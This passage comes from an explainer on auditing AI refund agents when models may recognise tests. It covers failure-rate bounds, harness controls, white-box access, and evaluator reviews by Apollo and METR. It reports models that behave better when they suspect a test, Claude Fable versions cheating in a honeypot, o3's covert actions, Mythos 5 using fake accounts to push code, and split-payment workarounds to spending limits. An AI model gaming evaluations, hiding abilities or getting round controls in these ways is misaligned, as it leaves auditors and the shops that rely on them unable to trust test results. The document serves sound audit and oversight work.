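For example, if an agent issues no wrongful refunds in 1,000 staged fraud attempts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in the audit is about 0.3%, because an agent that failed at that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of a clean result.

Now suppose the agent took a share a of the runs for tests and never pays a wrongful refund when it does so. Any failures would have to come from the remaining runs, which gives

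upper limit in runs taken for real = 0.3% / (1 − a)

| Share of runs taken for tests | Upper limit in runs taken for real | Clean runs needed to bring the limit back to 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 17.1% | 0.36% | about 1,200 |
| 90% | 3% | 10,000 |
| 99% | 30% | 100,000 |

The preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test 17.1% of the time in the imitation of Claude Code, and the other shares are invented. At 99%, the agent believed the customer was real in only about ten of the 1,000 runs.

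The limit for all real fraud attempts is slightly lower if the agent sometimes mistakes real attempts for tests. For example, if it takes 90% of staged attempts and 5% of real ones for tests, the limit is about 2.8% instead of 3%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the auditor wrote only 20 scripts and ran each one 50 times, and the agent always handled a given script the same way, the audit contains 20 independent observations instead of 1,000. The upper limit is then about 14%, without accounting for the possibility that the agent recognized the tests.

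It also assumes that the runs the agent took for real resemble real use. They may be milder than real use, because a blatant fraud attempt is more likely to look like a test. If so, the audit provides little evidence about how the agent treats a blatant attempt that it believes is real.

The biggest difficulty is that nobody directly observes how often a model recognises that it is being tested. How often it says so unprompted gives a low estimate, and how often it recognises a test when asked gives a rough high one. For Claude Opus 4.6, O'Brien reports 2.3% and 80%, which give upper limits on the failure rate of 0.31% and 1.5%. An auditor who can't narrow the range should report both limits.

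A product maker could fairly object that this is a worst case, since it supposes that suspicion prevents every failure. Let r be the failure rate under suspicion divided by the rate without it. Then

upper limit in runs taken for real = 0.3% / (1 − a × (1 − r))

When r is 0, this is the earlier formula. When r is 1, suspicion doesn't change the agent's behavior, and the limit is 0.3% for any a. If suspicion makes the agent behave worse, r is above 1 and the limit falls below 0.3%.

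The honeypot experiment on two versions of Claude Fable shows how much r can matter. Fable 5.2 cheated 7% of the time with the announcement and 34% without it, so its r was about 0.2. Fable 5.1 cheated 53% and 57% of the time, so its r was about 0.9. If refunds followed the same pattern and the agent recognised 90% of the tests, the upper limit would be about 1.05% for Fable 5.2 and 0.32% for Fable 5.1.

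Refunds may well follow a different pattern, so the auditor should measure r on the product itself. A scenario that produced no failures can't be used for this, because a rate of zero can't fall further. The auditor needs a more tempting version in which the agent sometimes pays, and has to run it with and without an announcement. The auditor must then assume that the ratio carries over to ordinary fraud attempts, and must state that assumption in the report. If the shop has logged enough fraud attempts, the auditor can also use replay as a separate check, comparing its forecasts with what happens later.

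### Comparing two products

Buyers often want to know which of two products is safer, but an audit can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose product A refuses every fraudulent refund request it takes for a test and pays 10% of the rest. It takes 90% of staged requests and 5% of real ones for tests. Product B pays 4% whether or not it suspects a test. The audit finds wrongful refunds in 1% of attempts on A and 4% on B, so A looks four times as safe. With real fraudsters, A pays 9.5% and B still pays 4%.

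After the hacking incident, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. If the developer and a government institute can't agree after studying the transcripts, an auditor who sees only two products' replies is unlikely to be able to tell which explanation is right.

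Rates of verbalised awareness won't resolve such a comparison if one product shows its reasoning and the other hides it. Telling both products that they are being tested helps more. If B's failure rate stays the same and A's drops sharply, the auditor has reason to distrust A's lead in the unannounced tests. Without such evidence, the auditor can still write that A failed less often than B in these tests, but should add that the difference may not hold for real customers.

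### Controls that work whatever the model believes

An auditor can make the strongest claims about software that restricts the agent from outside, such as the harness's £200 approval rule, which runs in ordinary code. O'Brien notes that test recognition is much less central to tests of containment and security than to tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

The auditor can test the harness without the model by sending it payment requests directly, in the format the model would use. If the harness holds a request for £340, it will do so whether the model classifies the customer as real or fake.

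This works only if the auditor looks for ways around the rule. An agent might refund £340 as two payments of £170, each below the limit. If the auditor waits for the agent to try this in staged conversations, the result again depends on the agent's behaviour, and an agent that suspects a test may not try it. The auditor should therefore attempt the split payment directly, along with other obvious workarounds such as store credit, a replacement sent to a new address or a request through a different tool.

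The claim also has to match the settings in use. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but that agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. An employee could therefore approve every refund made in conversations with customers, while an overnight job that clears old complaints issues refunds without approval.

Public information about such controls is patchy. The AI Agent Index found documentation of a sandbox or similar isolated environment for nine of its 30 products. For another nine it found no documented guardrails, so buyers can't count on those products having any.

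A spending limit also would not prevent a £60 refund to the wrong person. An auditor could ask the shop to enforce a rule in code that refunds go only to the card that paid for the order. Most of the uncertainty about the agent's behaviour in this scenario would then no longer matter.

### Who can see what

The measurements behind these claims require information that several companies hold separately. The table shows the usual arrangement when a product runs on another company's model.

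| Information | Model developer | Product maker | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Yes | Only if the model is open-weight | Only if the model is open-weight, or the developer agrees |
| Full reasoning | Yes | Varies by model, and may be only a summary | Only what the product displays |
| System prompt and tool definitions | In the requests it receives, if its contracts let staff read them | Yes | Only if the product maker shares them |
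| Usage logs | Requests to the model on the same terms, but not what happened afterwards | Yes, within its contracts with customers | Only if the product maker or its customer shares them |

Agent products vary widely in how much of their reasoning an outsider can see. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 products display detailed action records with visible reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning.

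Usually, no single party can measure the evaluation-deployment gap alone, whether it is the developer, the product maker or the auditor. The developer can check the model's internals for signs of evaluation awareness but doesn't know whether the shop later found a refund to be fraudulent. The product maker knows which requests were fraudulent but can't inspect a closed model. The auditor starts without access to the model's internals or the fraud records.

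For a customer-service audit, the product maker's information is probably the better place to start, especially the system prompt, any of the model's reasoning that the maker has, and a hundred logged fraud attempts. The maker can share these under a confidentiality agreement, and needs the model developer's permission only where the developer's terms restrict the use of reasoning.

### The case for white-box access

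In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argue that outsiders also need to see inside the model. Apollo tests models for the leading AI developers before release. The paper is about models that might escape human control, a larger worry than wrongful refunds, but its reasoning about evidence applies to both.

Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview and found unverbalised evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for verbalised awareness. An evaluator who could read only the model's reasoning would therefore have missed most of this awareness. Editing a model's reasoning or steering its activations also takes more than ordinary access. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo removed remarks about tests from o3's reasoning, and covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

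Apollo asks that outside evaluators receive at least the following:

- the model's raw reasoning and its intermediate activations
- the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions of it with fewer safeguards
- a steerable version, if the developer uses steering to suppress test awareness in its own tests
- any other form of access that the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it or can work equally well with an alternative.

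Apollo also argues that, without such access, evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and materially affects every test run. This is too strong as a description of current models, since the measured effects range from large to almost none. It makes more sense as a rule about the burden of proof, which in the calculation above means setting r to 0 until somebody has measured it.

The Mythos Preview figures show that deeper access can also reassure. If 6.5% were the share of whole audit runs in which a model silently suspected a test, the worst-case limit after 1,000 clean runs would rise only from 0.3% to 0.32%. Without that access, an auditor can't distinguish this case from one where the model recognised 90% of the runs as tests. But a low reading doesn't prove that the model rarely suspected a test, as the weak results of probes on the specially trained Qwen model showed.

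Developers have reasons to refuse auditors access. A version of a model with fewer safeguards would be dangerous if it leaked, and giving any outside team access to model internals creates another route for theft. Some of the information is also valuable to competitors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

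Apollo replies that it expects sensitive tests could take place in protected, isolated environments, but leaves the technical details to researchers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) are more specific in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They suggest showing some information only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share. The second idea creates a new problem for audits of evaluation awareness, because a model would then help decide what auditors learn about models.

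Some developers have started giving outside evaluators more access. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work at Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

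Access helps the evaluator more than the reader. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports METR's first results under close access. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where they still have to trust METR's judgement.

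All of these arrangements cover developers and their own models. The firm auditing the furniture shop's agent has no such agreement with the base model's developer and is unlikely to get one. More realistically, an evaluator with deep access could publish awareness measurements for each model version, which product auditors could use as a starting point. They would still have to test the harness separately.

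### How evaluators have worded their conclusions

Sometimes an auditor's most credible option is to draw no conclusion. Apollo Research, one of three outside groups that Anthropic lists as having tested Claude Opus 4.6, gave no formal assessment. It saw so much verbalised awareness of being tested in early versions that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic concluded from a much wider set of tests that the model was well aligned.

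Apollo declined to reach a conclusion about Opus 4.6, so its involvement is not evidence that the model was either dangerous or safe. A product maker could still advertise that outsiders had tested its agent, so an auditor who declines to reach a conclusion should insist that any public mention of the audit includes that fact.

METR has usually qualified its conclusions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would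 have detected a higher risk.

A conclusion based on a model's good behavior in tests is weaker if the model knew it was being tested. Conclusions based on a model's limited ability are less exposed to this problem, though they can fail if the model hid its abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

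Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, before the new access arrangements applied. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It made no redactions, and its feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but no changes to the conclusions. Readers can use these disclosures to judge how much weight to give the reviewers' agreement.

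In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again split its conclusion in two. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An overall verdict of "agree" would have hidden the second point. The shop's auditor might similarly find that the payment limit works but that the evidence on small refunds is too weak to support a conclusion.

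METR's reviews also show how to handle a document that keeps changing. When it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 in March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions and promised another if the public text changed in ways that affected its opinion. An agent product changes more often than a risk report, so its auditor needs such a commitment more.

### What standards and rules require

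Buyers of business software often look for certificates. The AI Agent Index found at least one compliance standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, for most of the products it covers. But it also found that business platforms treat safety mainly as compliance and data security.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI work. A certificate is evidence that the software company has policies, assigned responsibilities and a process for reviewing risks. It doesn't measure how often a particular agent fails, so the result doesn't depend on whether the agent can recognise a test, and it doesn't help an auditor deal with that problem.

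AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents, relies partly on testing them. A pass supports the claim that the agent met the criteria under the test conditions. The certificate isn't evidence that the testers measured awareness, so a buyer should ask them how often the agent appeared to recognise the tests and whether anyone compared the results with the agent's behaviour in real use.

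Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At higher levels, they see more private information and examine more of the organisation, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all these companies and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

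None of the eight principles in the proposal's summary names evaluation awareness, but an auditor could reasonably read one of them as covering it. That principle requires tests that measure what they are supposed to measure and resemble real conditions, with audit criteria protected against gaming. The levels rank how much an auditor relies on the company's word, but an honest company can still be wrong about a model that acts differently in tests.

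The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to a rule on the subject. According to Apollo Research's summary, it requires rigorous evaluations, methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators (for instance by underperforming on purpose), and safety margins that allow for the limits of the assessment. A developer that found no failures in 1,000 runs could use the worst-case calculation above as one such margin, planning for a failure rate of 3% instead of 0.3% until it had better evidence.

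These duties fall on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The company that sells the shop its agent would not normally be such a developer. Apollo also wants governments to clarify how much access for outside evaluators counts as state of the art under the code, which suggests the current text is unclear on this point.

### A model audit statement

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit. The statement below applies both recommendations to the furniture shop's agent. All its details are invented, and a real statement would name the exact model version.

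The upper limit comes from the same calculation as before, with 300 runs instead of 1,000. The software company keeps its system prompt confidential, so the auditor publishes a hash of it, a short code that changes if the text changes. Later readers can check whether the shop still uses the version the auditor tested.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Product | The shop's customer-service agent, version 4.2. The auditor tested it from 2 to 20 November 2026. |
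| Base model | Model M, version of 14 October 2026, through its developer's interface, with reasoning on. The software company did no further training. |
| Harness | The live system prompt (hash published), nine tools and memory. Refunds above £200 need an employee's approval. |
| Tests | 300 staged requests, each with its own script, for a refund of less than £200 on another person's order. |
| Failures | The auditor found no wrongful refunds. In two conversations the agent revealed the town where the real buyer lived. |
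| Failure rate in tests | The 95% upper limit for wrongful refunds in tests of this kind is 1.0%. |
| Awareness | The agent's reasoning mentioned a test in 4% of staged requests. When asked, the base model classed 60% of them as tests, along with 15% of 100 real fraud attempts. |
| Allowance for awareness | If suspicion prevents every wrongful refund, the upper limit for requests the agent takes for real is 1.0% using the 4% figure and 2.5% using the 60% figure. The auditor did not measure how suspicion changes the agent's behaviour. |
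| Payment control | The harness held all 50 refunds above £200 that the auditor requested directly. It at first allowed two refunds of £170 on one order. After a correction, it held all 20 further attempts to split a payment. |
| Access | The software company supplied the system prompt, the full reasoning and 100 logged fraud attempts. The auditor had no access to the base model's weights or activations. |
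| Independence | The software company paid a fixed fee. It could correct factual errors but could not veto or redact the findings. |
| Claims not made | The statement gives no rate for all customer conversations, no comparison with other products and no assurance about other shops that use the same software. |
| Expiry | The findings lapse on 31 May 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the base model, system prompt, tools, memory or refund rules, or if the shop discovers a wrongful refund by the agent. |
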